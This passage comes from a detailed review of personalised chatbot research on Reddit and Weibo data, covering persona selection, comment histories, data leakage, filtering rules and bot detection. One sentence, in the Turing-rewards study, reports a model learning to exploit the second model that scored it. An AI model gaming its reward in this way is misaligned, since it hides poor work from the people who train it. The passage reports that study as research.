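| 100 sentences chosen by the rules and a classifier | 72.5 |
| 100 random sentences from the same user | 73.8 |
| 100 random sentences from anyone | 66.9 |

The model scored 2.2 points lower with personas made of strangers' sentences than with no persona. With random sentences from the right user, it scored 6.9 points higher than with strangers' sentences, so it matters who wrote the text.

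The control also shows that the four rules contribute little. A hundred sentences chosen by the rules beat a hundred random sentences from the same user by only 0.6 points. With 50,000 test examples, the sampling error on each figure is about 0.2 points, so the rules probably help, but the paper does not report how much accuracy varies between training runs.

The model may therefore have learned mostly which topics a user writes about, and the same may be true of Google's user vectors. Mazaré and colleagues did not run a stricter control, which would fill the persona with sentences by other people from the same subreddits.

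To choose better persona sentences, Mazaré and colleagues trained a classifier to tell PERSONA-CHAT personas from random Reddit comments, then kept each user's highest-scoring sentences above a hand-set threshold. Accuracy fell by 0.6 points with 20 sentences and by 1.9 points with 100. They suggest that the selection became too narrow. Crowdworkers asked to invent a person in five sentences write about pets, jobs and favourite foods. A classifier trained on such sentences would score "I love my two dogs" higher than "I never trust a recipe without weights in grams", even if the second is a better guide to what the user will write next. Always taking the top scores also tends to collect similar sentences, while a random choice covers more of what a person writes about.

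### Back to PERSONA-CHAT

Mazaré and colleagues then tested whether Reddit training helps with the crowdworkers' conversations, using the reworded personas. The table gives top-1 accuracy in per cent. Random guessing would score 5% on PERSONA-CHAT, which has 20 candidates, and 1% on Reddit, which has 100.

| Training data | PERSONA-CHAT | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| PERSONA-CHAT only | 42.1 | 3.04 |
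| Reddit only | 25.6 | 74.4 |
| Reddit, then PERSONA-CHAT | 60.7 | 65.5 |
| None (keyword matching) | 20.7 | 5.6 |

After training on 700 million Reddit examples, the model was only five points better than keyword matching on PERSONA-CHAT. Mazaré and colleagues suspect that Reddit and PERSONA-CHAT personas differ too much in style. The conversations also differ, since two strangers introducing themselves rarely sound like a Reddit thread. Briefly training the model further on PERSONA-CHAT raised its score there to 60.7%, compared with 42.1% from training on PERSONA-CHAT alone, but lowered its Reddit score by 8.9 points.

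Part of that gain comes from the size of the network. PERSONA-CHAT is so small that Mazaré and colleagues had to cut the Transformer from four layers to two to stop it from memorising the data. Pretraining on Reddit let them use all four layers. They did not fine-tune a model pretrained on Reddit without personas, so the table also doesn't show whether the Reddit personas contributed to the transfer.

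### Comments from the test thread

Mazaré and colleagues divided their examples at random into training, validation and test sets, and built the personas from the training data only. This keeps the test reply itself out of the persona, but the rest of its thread may still get in, because they don't report keeping whole threads, or all of a user's comments, in the same set.

In the iron-pan thread from earlier, oak wrote comment A about bacon and later comment D, "Only if you rush it." Suppose that D is in the test set and A is in the training set. If A had contained "I always start with bacon", that sentence could be in oak's persona when the model has to find D, and it would reveal the subject of the thread. The persona could also include comments that oak wrote after D, or an exact copy of D if oak had posted the same words elsewhere.

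This is more likely for people who write little. If oak has 1,000 qualifying sentences, two of them from this thread, there is about a 19% chance that the 100 in the persona include at least one of those two. If oak has only 50, the persona includes them all. Nobody appears to have measured how much this raised the 74.4%. The random-sentence control does not show the size of the effect, since random sentences from the same user can also come from the test thread, while sentences from strangers almost never do. Some of the 6.9-point gap may therefore be leakage. The PERSONA-CHAT results do not have this problem.

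Later studies close the gap. *Learning to Retrieve User History and Generate User Profiles* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) predicts whether a comment will change the mind of someone who posted in r/ChangeMyView, a subreddit where people debate their opinions. It puts each poster in only one of the training, validation and test sets, and uses only what that person wrote before the post. *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs* (Schwager, Münker and colleagues, 2026) also separates users, and predicts each person's last reply from earlier ones.

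### Profiles written by language models

In recent work, a language model usually reads a user's posts and writes the profile. This allows for inference and summary, but the model can also add things the user never wrote. The four rules avoid this error because they only pick sentences the user wrote, though those sentences may still mislead.

Rahimzadeh, Moosavi Monazzah and colleagues (2025), in *Synthia*, had a language model write first-person life stories from users' posts on Bluesky, a social network similar to Twitter. They split 250 of the stories into single claims and checked each claim against the user's posts. When the model had fewer than 20 posts to work from, the posts contradicted or failed to support 42% of the claims. This fell to 25% with 100 to 200 posts and stayed there with more than 200. About 18% of the Synthia stories contradicted themselves, compared with 4% of the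 PERSONA-CHAT personas, although a persona of five short sentences has much less room for contradiction.

Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *HumanLLM* that some of their profiles of Reddit users described experiences the users had never had. They had a second language model score every profile for invented content, coverage and other qualities, and filtering by these scores cut the number of users from 102,861 to 75,661. Human raters then gave 120 samples from the filtered dataset an average of 4.65 out of 5, where 5 means no invention and high plausibility. Some false details were deliberate, because the researchers had a model replace private information, such as home addresses, with fictitious data before the profiles were written.

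Error rates are much lower when the model only has to extract separate facts. In *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 list personal attributes of 250 Reddit users and rate its confidence in each from 1 to 5. Two of the researchers checked 1,000 attributes and agreed with all those rated 4 or 5, which made up 98% of the total. Accuracy at the lower ratings was between 85% and 93%, but only a handful of attributes were rated that low. The researchers also compared the attributes only with what people wrote, and Reddit users do not always tell the truth about themselves. *Wiki-Talkie* (2026) reports a similar check of 50 profiles based on Wikipedia user pages. The pages supported all 50 profiles, apart from isolated slips such as a username that the model took for a separate entity. Those pages are an easier source than forum comments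 because people write them to describe themselves.

Researchers can now also instruct a model to avoid the "happy today" error. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), which uses summaries of Reddit users to tell them apart, tells its model to skip one-time mentions and temporary states such as being ill or looking for work. In *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild* (Li, Zhong and Kamalloo, 2026), the model removes contradictions, such as two current home towns with no sign of a move, before it writes the profile.

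A language model given a short profile can invent things about the user, even when the profile is accurate. In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) gave 12 language models three facts about a made-up user and asked for personal content, such as a gift idea or a description of the user's flat. Depending on the model, 35% to 49% of the claims about the user had no basis in the three facts. The rate was 27% for the most concrete task and 59% for the most imaginative. Facebook's ranker made the same kind of mistake with the student in Scotland.

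A profile that is faithful to a user's history does not always improve predictions either. Park and colleagues compared three existing ways of summarising a user's history, each with three models that predicted whether the user changed their mind. In seven of the nine combinations, the summary gave a lower F1 score than no profile. F1 combines the share of changed minds a model finds with the share of its predicted changes that are correct. On a second measure, which does not depend on the model's cutoff between yes and no, five of the nine did better than no profile. Park and colleagues' own method trains the profile writer on whether its profiles lead to correct predictions, and it had the highest F1 with all three models. The useful facts about a person depend on the question, which may also be why Facebook's classifier did harm.

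The closest successor to the four rules is the method in Gjurković (2025), *A Computational Framework for Interpretable Text-Based Personality Assessment from Social Media*, which matches sentences from users' Reddit comments to items in established personality questionnaires. A reader can see which sentences led to each judgement, and the system can decline to judge a trait when it finds too few. His earlier experiments with conventional models show why this care is needed. Their predictions of Big Five traits correlated only 0.2 to 0.4 with users' reported test results, although gender could be predicted from the same comments with over 90% accuracy.

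Schwager and colleagues more recently ran a test similar to the random-sentence control on English posts from X, formerly Twitter. They fine-tuned a language model with 8 billion parameters to write a user's reply and measured how far its meaning was from the user's real reply, so lower is better. The distance was 0.418 with no information about the user, 0.407 with a biography written by a language model, 0.399 with the user's earlier replies, and 0.397 with both. The differences are small, and most of what the model could predict came from the post and from how people on X generally write. But the earlier replies helped more than the biography, and developers can use them without having to produce a biography.

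## NVIDIA's 2020 dialogue model: a writer's past comments as context

Facebook's rules would keep "I own two cats" and drop "Don't bother with the expensive one", which contains neither "I" nor "my". The second sentence may be the better guide to how its writer talks. Boyd and colleagues at NVIDIA complained that persona chatbots kept to the stated facts but otherwise all had the same average style. In 2020, they built a model that instead receives the account's reference history, which is up to eight comments the writer posted elsewhere on Reddit, in their original wording. The username serves only to find these comments; it has no vector, and the model never receives it.

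### Ten million conversations from six months

Boyd and colleagues took Pushshift comments from October 2018 to March 2019 for training and from April 2019 for testing. Their program went through the paths in each comment tree from longest to shortest and kept a path only if it met six conditions:

1. it has at least 5 turns;
2. it has at most 15 turns;
3. at least one turn has a score of 4 or more;
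4. every turn has at least three words;
5. it shares no more than two turns with paths already kept;
6. no turn comes from a subreddit marked "not safe for work", Reddit's label for adult content.

Only one comment in the path needs a good score, but under the fourth rule, a single "Thanks!" disqualifies the whole path. Under the fifth, two paths that split after their second turn can both stay. If they split after the third, the program keeps only the one it reached first.

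The training set has 10.3 million conversations with 72.6 million turns, about seven per conversation. Boyd and colleagues report 10.5 million users, but they probably counted many people several times. To save memory, their program processed each month separately, and it found 1.9 million users in April 2019 alone. Six such months would total about 11 million users if the program counted returning users as new each month.

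The program then saved up to eight of each user's highest-scoring comments, along with any parent comment each one answered. It saved an average of 7.1 per user, and about half of them had no parent comment. These references come from the same month as the conversation, so they reflect what the person cared about at the time, whereas Facebook built its personas without regard to date.

However, the paper reports no rule that a reference must be older than the reply it helps to predict, so a comment from 28 March could help the model guess what the same person wrote on 3 March. The formal definition also excludes only comments from the same conversation, which would allow a comment from another branch of the thread, although the text describes the references as comments on other posts. Some of the benefit of using comment history may therefore be leakage, as with Facebook's personas.

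### What the model receives

The model is a version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. It predicts one speaker at a time. Suppose the speaker is oak in the iron-pan thread, which is too short for the first rule but shows the layout. The model receives these texts in order:

| Text | Written by | Token type | Counts towards the error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Which flour for pizza?" | a stranger, in another thread | parent comment | no |
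| "Bread flour, honestly" | oak, in that thread | reference reply | no |
| Title | tern | other speaker | no |
| A: "Bacon, the fat seasons it." | oak | target speaker | yes |
| B: "Doesn't it stick?" | fern | other speaker | no |
| D: "Only if you rush it." | oak | target speaker | yes |

Each token type has its own learned vector, which the model adds to the vector of every token of that type. These vectors let the model distinguish oak's words from the background. To imitate fern, the program loads fern's references, counts only the errors on B, and drops D because it comes after fern's last turn.

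The history and the conversation can each take up to 512 tokens. If the history is too long, the program cuts it from the end, and if the conversation is too long, it cuts the oldest part. Seven references, half of them with a parent comment, leave roughly 48 tokens per text, so one long comment can push out several short ones.

Training maximises the probability of the conversation **c** given the reference histories **r**:

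$$\log p_\theta(\mathbf{c}\mid\mathbf{r})=\sum_{j}\sum_{t}\log p_\theta\!\left(x_{j,t}\mid x_{j,<t},\;\mathbf{x}_{<j},\;\mathbf{r}_j\right)$$

Here x_{j,t} is token t of turn j. The model predicts it from the earlier tokens of the same turn, all earlier turns, and r_j, the comment history of whoever wrote turn j. Without r_j, this is an ordinary dialogue model.

Boyd and colleagues also tried processing the history with a separate network. In one version, the main network had access to the separate network's output for every word of the history. In the other, it received only one vector, much like a Google user vector computed on the spot. With about 360 million parameters each, these versions had perplexities of 22.09 and 22.43, against 19.10 for the plain layout above. Even with twice the parameters, they did worse than the plain layout.

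### Eight comments or a bigger model

The next comparison used models that NVIDIA had pretrained on general text and then fine-tuned on Reddit:

| Parameters | Reference history | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 117 million | yes | 23.14 |
| 355 million | no | 19.39 |
| 355 million | yes | 18.92 |
| 774 million | yes | 17.18 |
| 1.2 billion | yes | 16.08 |
| 8.3 billion | yes | 13.24 |

(The paper's abstract gives 13.14 for the largest model.)

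Giving the model a writer's past comments lowers perplexity by 0.47. This makes each correct token about 2.5% more likely on average, and a reply of 20 tokens about 1.6 times as likely. A model would need roughly a quarter more parameters to get the same improvement, judging by the step from 355 to 774 million parameters. The largest model makes each correct token about 75% more likely than the smallest does, but it has 71 times as many parameters.

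The gain from history looks small beside the five-point drop in perplexity that Li and colleagues got from speaker vectors on Twitter, although the two are hard to compare. It may be small partly because the NVIDIA model without history already saw up to 14 earlier turns. In a long exchange, some of those turns are by the person it is imitating, so it could learn from them that oak is curt and never uses capitals. Boyd and colleagues trained the version without history only at 355 million parameters, so their results do not show whether larger models make better use of a person's past comments.

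Pretraining on other text also mattered. A model trained only on Reddit reached 19.10 after about 51 million examples, while a pretrained one reached 18.92 after about 9 million.

### Near-even preferences

Boyd and colleagues then hired raters on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The raters saw 375 real conversations of two, four or eight turns, each with two versions of the last turn. They judged which version seemed more human, better matched the speaker's reference history, was better written, and fitted the conversation better. They could also answer "both" or "neither". Each pair of figures in the table below gives the percentage who preferred the model's reply, then the percentage who preferred the real one.

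| Question | 355 million, no history | 355 million, history | 8.3 billion, history |
|---|---|---|---|
| More human | 31.0 – 34.6 | 32.0 – 33.9 | 37.4 – 40.4 |
| Closer to past comments | 37.0 – 40.8 | 38.1 – 39.8 | 41.9 – 37.9 |
| Better written | 29.0 – 35.5 | 31.1 – 33.5 | 41.8 – 42.3 |
| More coherent | 31.6 – 38.9 | 32.1 – 36.1 | 40.2 – 41.8 |

The abstract attributes the rise from 31% to 37% on the first question to growing the model from 117 million to 8.3 billion parameters. But the 31% belongs to the 355-million model without history, and the study included no 117-million model. The real replies also rose on that question, from 34.6% to 40.4%, because fewer raters answered "both", so the gap between model and human barely changed. On writing quality, the gap narrowed from 6.5 points to 0.5.

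Most of these gaps could be due to chance. Each comparison began with at most 1,125 judgements, and Boyd and colleagues then discarded a third of the labels because the raters had rushed or skipped a survey, so a gap under about five points means little. All three raters agreed about 10% of the time, roughly as often as if they had chosen at random in the same proportions. When raters compared the two 355-million-parameter models directly, they rated the one with history slightly higher on matching past comments (40.5% to 38.9%) and slightly lower on seeming human (30.6% to 33.9%). Boyd and colleagues acknowledge that a study with enough statistical power would have been too expensive.

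In longer conversations, the model without history drifted away from the speaker's style, while the model with history stayed closer to it but wrote worse replies. Boyd and colleagues suspect that the reference comments made the replies worse because they usually have nothing to do with the topic, and suggest searching for relevant ones instead.

In one sample conversation, the model writes "i" in lower case for a speaker whose reference comments do the same. In another, a game developer's account signs its message with the initials ET, apparently because several employees share the account. The model ends its next message from that account with the initials WH, so it had learned a habit of the account rather than of one person.

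### The trouble with someone's best comments

Boyd and colleagues don't explain why they chose the highest-scoring comments, and they didn't compare them with random or recent ones. The choice probably works as a simple quality filter, since it keeps out spam and one-word replies when the writer has better comments. But a score also depends on how many people saw the comment, which favours big subreddits and early replies to popular posts. The references with no parent comment are consistent with this bias. The model may be given oak's jokes under popular posts as context and then have to generate oak's next reply in a ten-turn argument about pans.

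People who are often rude or unpopular will look more agreeable in their eight best comments than they usually are. This doesn't affect people with eight comments or fewer in the month, because the program takes all their comments. The bias therefore grows with the number of comments a person posts.

It also affects the human study, where raters judged how well each reply matched these references. The largest model beat the real person, 41.9% to 37.9%. A person's reply need not resemble their eight best-received comments, so this is weak evidence that the model captured how the person writes.

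The closest test of how to choose examples is *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025). Wang, Tripto and colleagues gave language models five texts by one author and a summary of a sixth, and asked for the sixth in the author's style. For 100 Reddit authors, a separate program trained to recognise authors placed the true author among its top five guesses 35.4% of the time when the examples were random, and 16.6% when they were on the same topic as the target. They explain that a narrow choice of examples hides the variety in a person's writing. Choosing examples of similar length to the target left the top-five rate unchanged but lowered another measure of style from 71.8% to 56.6%. Giving ten examples instead of two made little difference.

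Wang and colleagues did not test high-scoring examples. Their texts were also long for Reddit, with an average length of 333, and their models dated from 2024 and 2025. Still, their result counts against the NVIDIA paper's proposed remedy, at least for style. Relevant past comments may help a model guess what someone will say on a topic but make it worse at sounding like that person.

With longer inputs, developers can avoid much of the choice of which past comments to include. *How Large Language Models play humans in online conversations* (2025) simulated Reddit discussions of the 2016 US election with GPT-4. Its prompt included every comment a user had written in the previous year, the message each one answered, and the username. The username, which the NVIDIA model was not given, could influence the reply if it revealed something about the user.

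### Histories from Weibo

Qian and colleagues at Renmin University of China also moved from profiles to histories. They objected that user vectors "cannot directly interact with dialogue texts". A vector is a summary fixed during training, so a model cannot use it to look up what the person once said about a particular subject.

The group first built a dataset, *Pchatbot* (Qian, Li and colleagues, 2020), from a year of replies on Weibo, a Chinese service similar to Twitter. They started with 341 million post-reply pairs and kept 139.4 million after cleaning, written by 23.4 million users, or about six replies each. For their standard benchmarks, they kept 420,000 users for ranking models, with an average history of 32.3 replies, and 300,000 for generating models, with an average of 11.4. Each group is less than 2% of the original users. A second collection, from Chinese legal forums, has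 59.4 million replies by 203,636 people, or about 292 each, because the same lawyers answer many questions.

The Pchatbot team removed emoticons and shortened repeated characters, so that a long "hahahaha" became "haha". This reduced noise, but it also removed details that a model of a person's style should learn, such as how they laugh in writing.

The Pchatbot experiments also show why results on users with long histories are hard to interpret. Models matched real replies better for users who had written more, and the advantage of a model with user vectors over an ordinary model grew with the amount of history. But the ordinary model also did better on these users, although it had no information about who was writing, so they were evidently easier to predict anyway, perhaps because they supplied more of the training data.

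In *One Chatbot Per Person*, Ma and colleagues required more than ten replies per user and put each user's replies in time order so that the test replies came last. In their model, one network condenses all of a user's past replies into a general profile. Another compares the new message with messages the user answered before and gives more weight to the replies that followed similar ones. If someone writes that the new MAC is beautiful, the general profile can help the model decide whether this means a laptop or a lipstick.

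On Weibo, the full model scored 9.32 on BLEU-1, compared with 7.73 without the general profile and 8.50 without the message-specific one, so a broad picture of the user helped more than the replies relevant to the message. The score was highest with about 25 past replies and became unstable above 30, which Ma and colleagues attribute to noise. A version that could only copy words from the user's past replies scored highest on overlap with that history, but its BLEU-1 fell to 4.98, so measures of personalisation that count shared words can give high scores to a model that merely copies.

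### From millions of users to 56

*PRIME* (Zhang, Beauchamp and Wang, 2025) required much more of each user. It used r/ChangeMyView, where the person who posts an opinion awards a "delta" to any reply that changes their mind. The task is to find the reply that earned a delta among about 48 replies to the same post. Each person's history consists of past replies that did or did not persuade them, so it reflects what convinces that person more than how they write.

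Authors qualified if they had awarded at least ten deltas between 2013 and 2022 and at least one in 2023 or 2024, and only 56 did. Removing questions that a model could answer by picking the generally popular reply left 41 authors and 133 questions, with 7,514 past exchanges, or about 183 per author.

Adding an author's three most recent exchanges to the prompt did little in this test. It raised the combined scores of four of six language models by at most 1.1 points out of 100 and lowered another's by 2.4. Zhang and colleagues also compared recent exchanges with exchanges on similar topics, using two models. Recent exchanges did better for one model and about equally well for the other. Training a small set of extra weights on each author's history helped all six models, by 1.5 to 7 points. This returns to Google's idea of learning numbers for every account, but with far more numbers and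 far fewer accounts. The final system also has the model reason about the author before it answers, and it leaves past exchanges out of the prompt because including them lowered the scores.

Zhang and colleagues checked whether their system used the right person's history by swapping in someone else's. Scores fell, most of all when the other person was similar. A similar person's weights probably push the model confidently towards the wrong reply, while a very different person's have little bearing on the question. Swapping in a similar person is a stricter check than swapping in a random stranger, but the test had 133 questions, so one answer changes accuracy by about 0.75 percentage points.

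Eight seems to be a common minimum for less demanding studies. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, required eight threads per user in 14 subreddits, which left 1,282 people. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on a reward from a second model, which compared the generated reply with the real one and scored how likely the generated one was to be the person's. They capped the reward once the generated reply looked slightly more human than the real one, because in early trials the model had learned to exploit the second model.

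The researchers took 100 test examples from people outside the training data and collected six human judgements on each. Judges picked the model's reply over the real one 50% of the time, compared with 41% for a version without the reward training. They found the Reddit comparisons hard. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a model people cannot tell from the writer is also useful for impersonation.

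Jain, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLMs to Mimic the Conversational Dynamics of Reddit Communities*, also required at least eight other comments from each commenter. They collected 12,000 posts from r/science, kept comments with at least five comments above them, and asked Gemini 1.0 Pro, a Google model from 2023, to write each comment in its author's style. Its replies were too formal, with too little joy and too much anger. They matched the real comments on whether anger was present only 54% of the time. The figure for love was 99%, probably because people seldom express love on r/science. The paper has no condition without past comments, so its results cannot show whether including them helped.

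The requirements and the resulting numbers of accounts line up like this:

| Work | What an account needed | Accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Boyd and colleagues | a turn in a qualifying conversation | up to 10.5 million |
| Mazaré and colleagues | a sentence that passes the four rules | 4.6 million |
| Al-Rfou and colleagues | about 922 comments | 400,000 |
| Ma and colleagues, Reddit data | more than ten replies | 315,340 |
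| Wang and colleagues, Turing rewards | eight threads in 14 subreddits | 1,282 |
| Zhang and colleagues, PRIME | ten deltas awarded, and one more later | 56 |

The number of people kept falls steeply when their history must be of a particular kind, in a particular place, and on both sides of a date, because even in an archive of billions of comments, few people have done the same rare thing ten times. Requiring a longer history does not by itself explain the drop. Google required the most text and still kept 400,000 people, since it drew on nine calendar years and every subreddit.

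### Pooling people instead

One way to avoid the choice is to model groups. For *RedditPersona*, Ghaffari, Goodarzi and colleagues (2026) collected 16 million comments from 112 subreddits about city life and well-being. They kept the 301,429 users who had written at least ten comments in at least two subreddits, then sorted them into communities in five ways: by main subreddit, shared subreddits, similarity of writing, a mix of the last two, and who replied to whom. For each method, they fine-tuned a small set of extra weights for a 3-billion-parameter language model and named the writer's community in the prompt.

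Sorting by subreddit produced the most recognisable communities. A classifier identifying which of ten communities a generated reply belonged to scored an F1 of 0.262, against about 0.1 for guessing. Sorting by similar writing gave only 0.132. But similar writing did better on MAUVE, a measure of how closely generated text resembles real text, scoring 0.205 against 0.079 for subreddits. The model trained on everyone together scored 0.239, though on far fewer samples. Naming the subreddit seems to make the model write like a typical member, and real communities contain many people who are not typical. Ghaffari and colleagues leave a comparison with models of individual users to future work.

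## DialoGPT and Meena: what gets filtered out

Google, Facebook and NVIDIA kept Reddit's usernames so that their models could learn who was speaking. DialoGPT and Meena were general chatbots, and their developers had little use for the names. The DialoGPT paper doesn't mention using them, and the Meena team used them only to remove bots. Both teams concentrated on filtering out comments that a chatbot should never learn from. Facebook's BlenderBot, also from 2020, started from similar filtering rules.

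### Three lists of rules

Meeting any one condition in a column is enough for removal.

| What the rule checks | DialoGPT | Meena | BlenderBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author | no rule | username contains "bot" | account is on a list of known bots |
| Length | context and reply exceed 200 words together | under 2 or over 128 tokens | under 5 characters or over 128 tokens; over 2,048 characters without a space |
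| Links | in the context or the reply | anywhere in the message | anywhere in the comment |
| Language | reply has none of the 50 commonest English words | under 70% of characters are letters | comes from a known non-English subreddit, or starts with a non-ASCII character (one outside the basic English set) |
| Markup and deletion | reply contains "[" or "]" | no rule | marked as removed or deleted |
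| Repetition | reply repeats a run of at least three words | message occurs more than 100 times, or largely copies its parent | no rule |
| Bland phrases | at least 90% of the reply's three-word sequences are very common | no rule | no rule |
| Offensive language | blocklist of phrases; many subreddits excluded | commercial classifier | no rule |
| Position | no rule | no rule | deeper than 7 levels in the thread |

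DialoGPT has no rule for deleted comments, but its markup rule catches them because the marker "[deleted]" contains square brackets. Meena's limit of 100 repeats catches them too, since Al-Rfou and colleagues found the exact text "[deleted]" 2,419 times in the comments of 2014 alone. But DialoGPT's markup rule applies only to the reply, so a reply to a deleted comment can stay in the data with "[deleted]" as its context.

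The filtering rules also differ in how much they remove along with a bad comment. DialoGPT's rules drop one training example, while Meena's and BlenderBot's drop the comment and everything below it in the tree. If fern's "Doesn't it stick?" broke a rule in the iron-pan thread, they would also drop oak's answer. The losses grow with depth. If one comment in ten broke a rule at random, a comment with six others above it would survive only 48% of the time (0.9⁷). Adiwardana and colleagues write that they dropped whole sub-trees for simplicity.

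### Eight comments through the lists

The comments below are invented. The last column assumes that BlenderBot's list of known bots includes Reddit's AutoModerator but not a hobbyist's bot that posts facts about pans.

| Account and comment | Worth keeping? | DialoGPT | Meena | BlenderBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoModerator: "Hi tern, please add a photo of your pan to the post." | no | kept | kept | dropped |
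| pan_fact_bot: "Iron fact of the day: it rusts when it stays wet." | no | kept | dropped | kept |
| botanist_jo: "Basil hates a cold windowsill, so I keep mine by the oven." | yes | kept | dropped | kept |
| fern: "Thanks!" | no, bland | dropped | dropped | kept |
| moss: "Cast iron, medium heat." | yes | dropped | kept | kept |
| oak: "350°F for 20 min, then 425°F for 5." | yes | kept | dropped | kept |
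| moss: "“Seasoning” is just oil that baked onto the metal." | yes | kept | kept | dropped |
| pan_deals: "Message me for half off any pan in the shop." | no | kept | kept | kept |

Meena removes comments from users whose names contain "bot", which catches a botanist and misses AutoModerator. AutoModerator's greeting includes tern's name, so the text changes each time and the repetition rule misses it too. DialoGPT's test for English treats Moss's cooking advice as foreign because it contains no very common word. Oak's oven times are filtered out because they are mostly digits. BlenderBot drops the comment about seasoning because it opens with a curly quotation mark, which is a non-ASCII character. The advertisement has no link, so it passes all three models' filters.

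Most of these mistakes do little harm in a dataset of a billion comments, provided that the losses are scattered. But some filters remove certain kinds of comment more than others. A rule against digits removes recipes, sports scores and prices more often than it removes opinions, and a rule against links removes many of the comments that cite a source. A model trained on the remaining comments will have less practice at those kinds of reply.

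### How many comments come from bots?

Nobody appears to have measured the share of all Reddit comments that bots write. The best recent count, in *Mapping the Reddit Bot Ecosystem* (Sun, Gaskin and colleagues, 2026), found 3,389 accounts that Reddit users had identified as bots and rated at least ten times by replying "good bot" or "bad bot". AutoModerator alone has written more than 600 million comments since July 2015 and is now about ten times as active as all the others combined. The study undercounts covert bots because they tend to delete their accounts before they collect ten votes.

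If AutoModerator posted at a steady rate, that figure implies it wrote about 190 million comments between July 2015 and the end of 2018, roughly 5% of the 3.7 billion that Henderson and colleagues processed for those years. Sun and colleagues describe its dominance as growing, so the true share was probably lower.

The share of bot comments also varies by subreddit. Bhattacharya, Yoon and colleagues (2024) compared 107,006 subreddits in *Bottom-up Systems at Scale* and found that bot comments rise slightly more slowly than the number of users (an exponent of about 0.95), while comments in general rise faster (1.12 to 1.18). A subreddit with 100 times as many users would have about 80 times as many bot comments but at least 170 times as many comments overall. Bot comments should therefore make up a larger share of the data from small subreddits.

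Automated accounts can be a small share of users and still post most of a certain kind of content. *Drifts and Shifts* (2019) looked for accounts with more than 10,000 comments in seven months and little variation in comment length, and concluded that automated accounts were a detectable but irrelevant percentage of users. But in the Reddit data of *Towards Understanding the Information Ecosystem Through the Lens of Multiple Web Communities* (2019), a single bot, SnapshillBot, posted 82% of all links to the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. All three training lists would remove those comments because they contain links.

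Usernames are a better clue to bots than the botanist example suggests. *Deliberate Exposure to Opposing Views and its Association with Behavior and Rewards* (2024) looked for bots among users of political subreddits by measuring how similar each account's comments were to one another, and found 111. Another 28 accounts had varied comments but a name containing a word such as "bot", "auto" or "Reddit", and a manual check showed that 26 of them were also bots. Similarity alone would have missed about a fifth of the bots identified.

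Searching usernames for "bot" still misses many bots. Sun and colleagues mention Roboragi, which posts information about anime, and VisualMod, an AI character that became popular in 2023, neither of which has "bot" in its name. A third method is to search the text of comments. *Incivility in Public Health Policy Discussions Spills Over to Public Engagement* (2025) removed comments with phrases such as "I am a bot" from a climate change dataset. This catches AutoModerator's standard notices but misses bots that don't announce themselves.

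Repetition is weaker evidence of a bot than it looks, because people also post repetitively by hand, as Graham and Carlon (2026) point out in *On the Internet no-one knows you're not a bot*, a study of the mass posting of a mushroom emoji on Reddit. The distinction hardly matters for training a chatbot, which learns nothing from the thousandth copy of a post, whether a person or a bot wrote it. It matters more for determining whether a username represents a person.

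### What was left

After filtering, DialoGPT had 147,116,725 training instances with 1.8 billion words, from Reddit threads of 2005 to 2017. That is about 12 words per instance, which is very short for a whole path of comments, so the word count probably covers only the replies. Meena had 867 million context-response pairs with 40 billion words. Its paper describes the source as public social media conversations and does not name the site. Neither paper reports how much data it started with, so the amount removed by filtering is unknown. BlenderBot trained first on the 1.5 billion comments left after filtering and was then fine-tuned on small, clean datasets.

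Henderson and colleagues filtered the least. Their repository, built at the London company PolyAI, drops an example only if the message or the reply is too short, too long, or consists of "[deleted]" or "[removed]". Of the eight comments above, it would drop only "Thanks!", which has fewer than nine characters. It doesn't filter out bots, but each example keeps both authors' usernames, so users can filter them out themselves. The team published the scripts rather than the data, so anyone can change the limits and rebuild the set. Building it took 409 machines an hour and 40 minutes.

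In *A Large-Scale Chinese Short-Text Conversation Dataset*, usually called LCCC, Wang, Ke and colleagues (2020) took the opposite approach and selected users unlikely to be bots instead of looking for bots. They chose users who commented under the posts of professional news media, which robot accounts seldom follow, and collected the discussions under those users' own posts. Of the 79 million conversations they collected from Weibo, they kept 6.8 million, about 9%.

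The LCCC rules remove advertisements, generic replies and replies identical to the post. Blacklists remove any conversation that contains swear words, dialect, people's names, emoji or specialist terms, such as the antibiotic levofloxacin. These rules cannot detect a reply that has nothing to do with the post, so the team had people label 100,000 conversations and trained a classifier on them. The classifier also rejects replies that are incomplete, that would soon go out of date, or that mention a festival or place missing from the post. A second classifier, trained on 10,000 labelled messages, detects posts that make no sense without outside context. On test data, the first classifier was right 74% of the time and the second 78%, so they must have let through a good deal of noise and removed many good conversations.

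Wang and colleagues also made a larger set of 12 million dialogues, about 13% of the raw material, by adding other Chinese collections and lowering the classifier's threshold. They pretrained the same model on each set, fine-tuned both versions on another Weibo dataset, and had three judges rate 200 replies from each on a scale from 0 to 2. The version trained on the strict set scored 1.152 and the one trained on the larger set scored 1.217, while a model without this pretraining scored 1.084. With 200 replies from each, the gap between the two sets is too small to be conclusive, but there is no sign that stricter cleaning made up for the smaller amount of data.

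### Why bland replies win

According to Al-Rfou and colleagues, 47,537 different users posted the 52,259 "Thanks!" comments of 2014. "Yes." appeared 50,923 times, ":(" 35,415 times and "Why?" 26,976 times. These repeated comments are ordinary conversation, since spam would come from a few accounts.

Still, 50,000 comments are a tiny part of a year on Reddit. Bland replies dominate a chatbot's output even though they don't dominate its training data, because the rest of the probability is spread across many specific replies. Suppose 2% of people would answer a certain message with "I don't know", and the other 98% would be split evenly among 980 specific answers, at 0.1% each. "I don't know" is then 20 times as likely as any other reply, so a model that picks the most probable reply will choose it every time.

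Adiwardana and colleagues show this with the question "Why do you like the ocean?" When Meena searched for the most probable replies, most of the top ten were versions of "I don't like the ocean, I love it". They instead draw 20 replies at random, slightly favouring common words, and keep the most probable one. With this method, the replies about the ocean mentioned snorkelling, the smell of the beach and a degree in marine biology. In the earlier example, 20 plain random draws would miss "I don't know" two times out of three.

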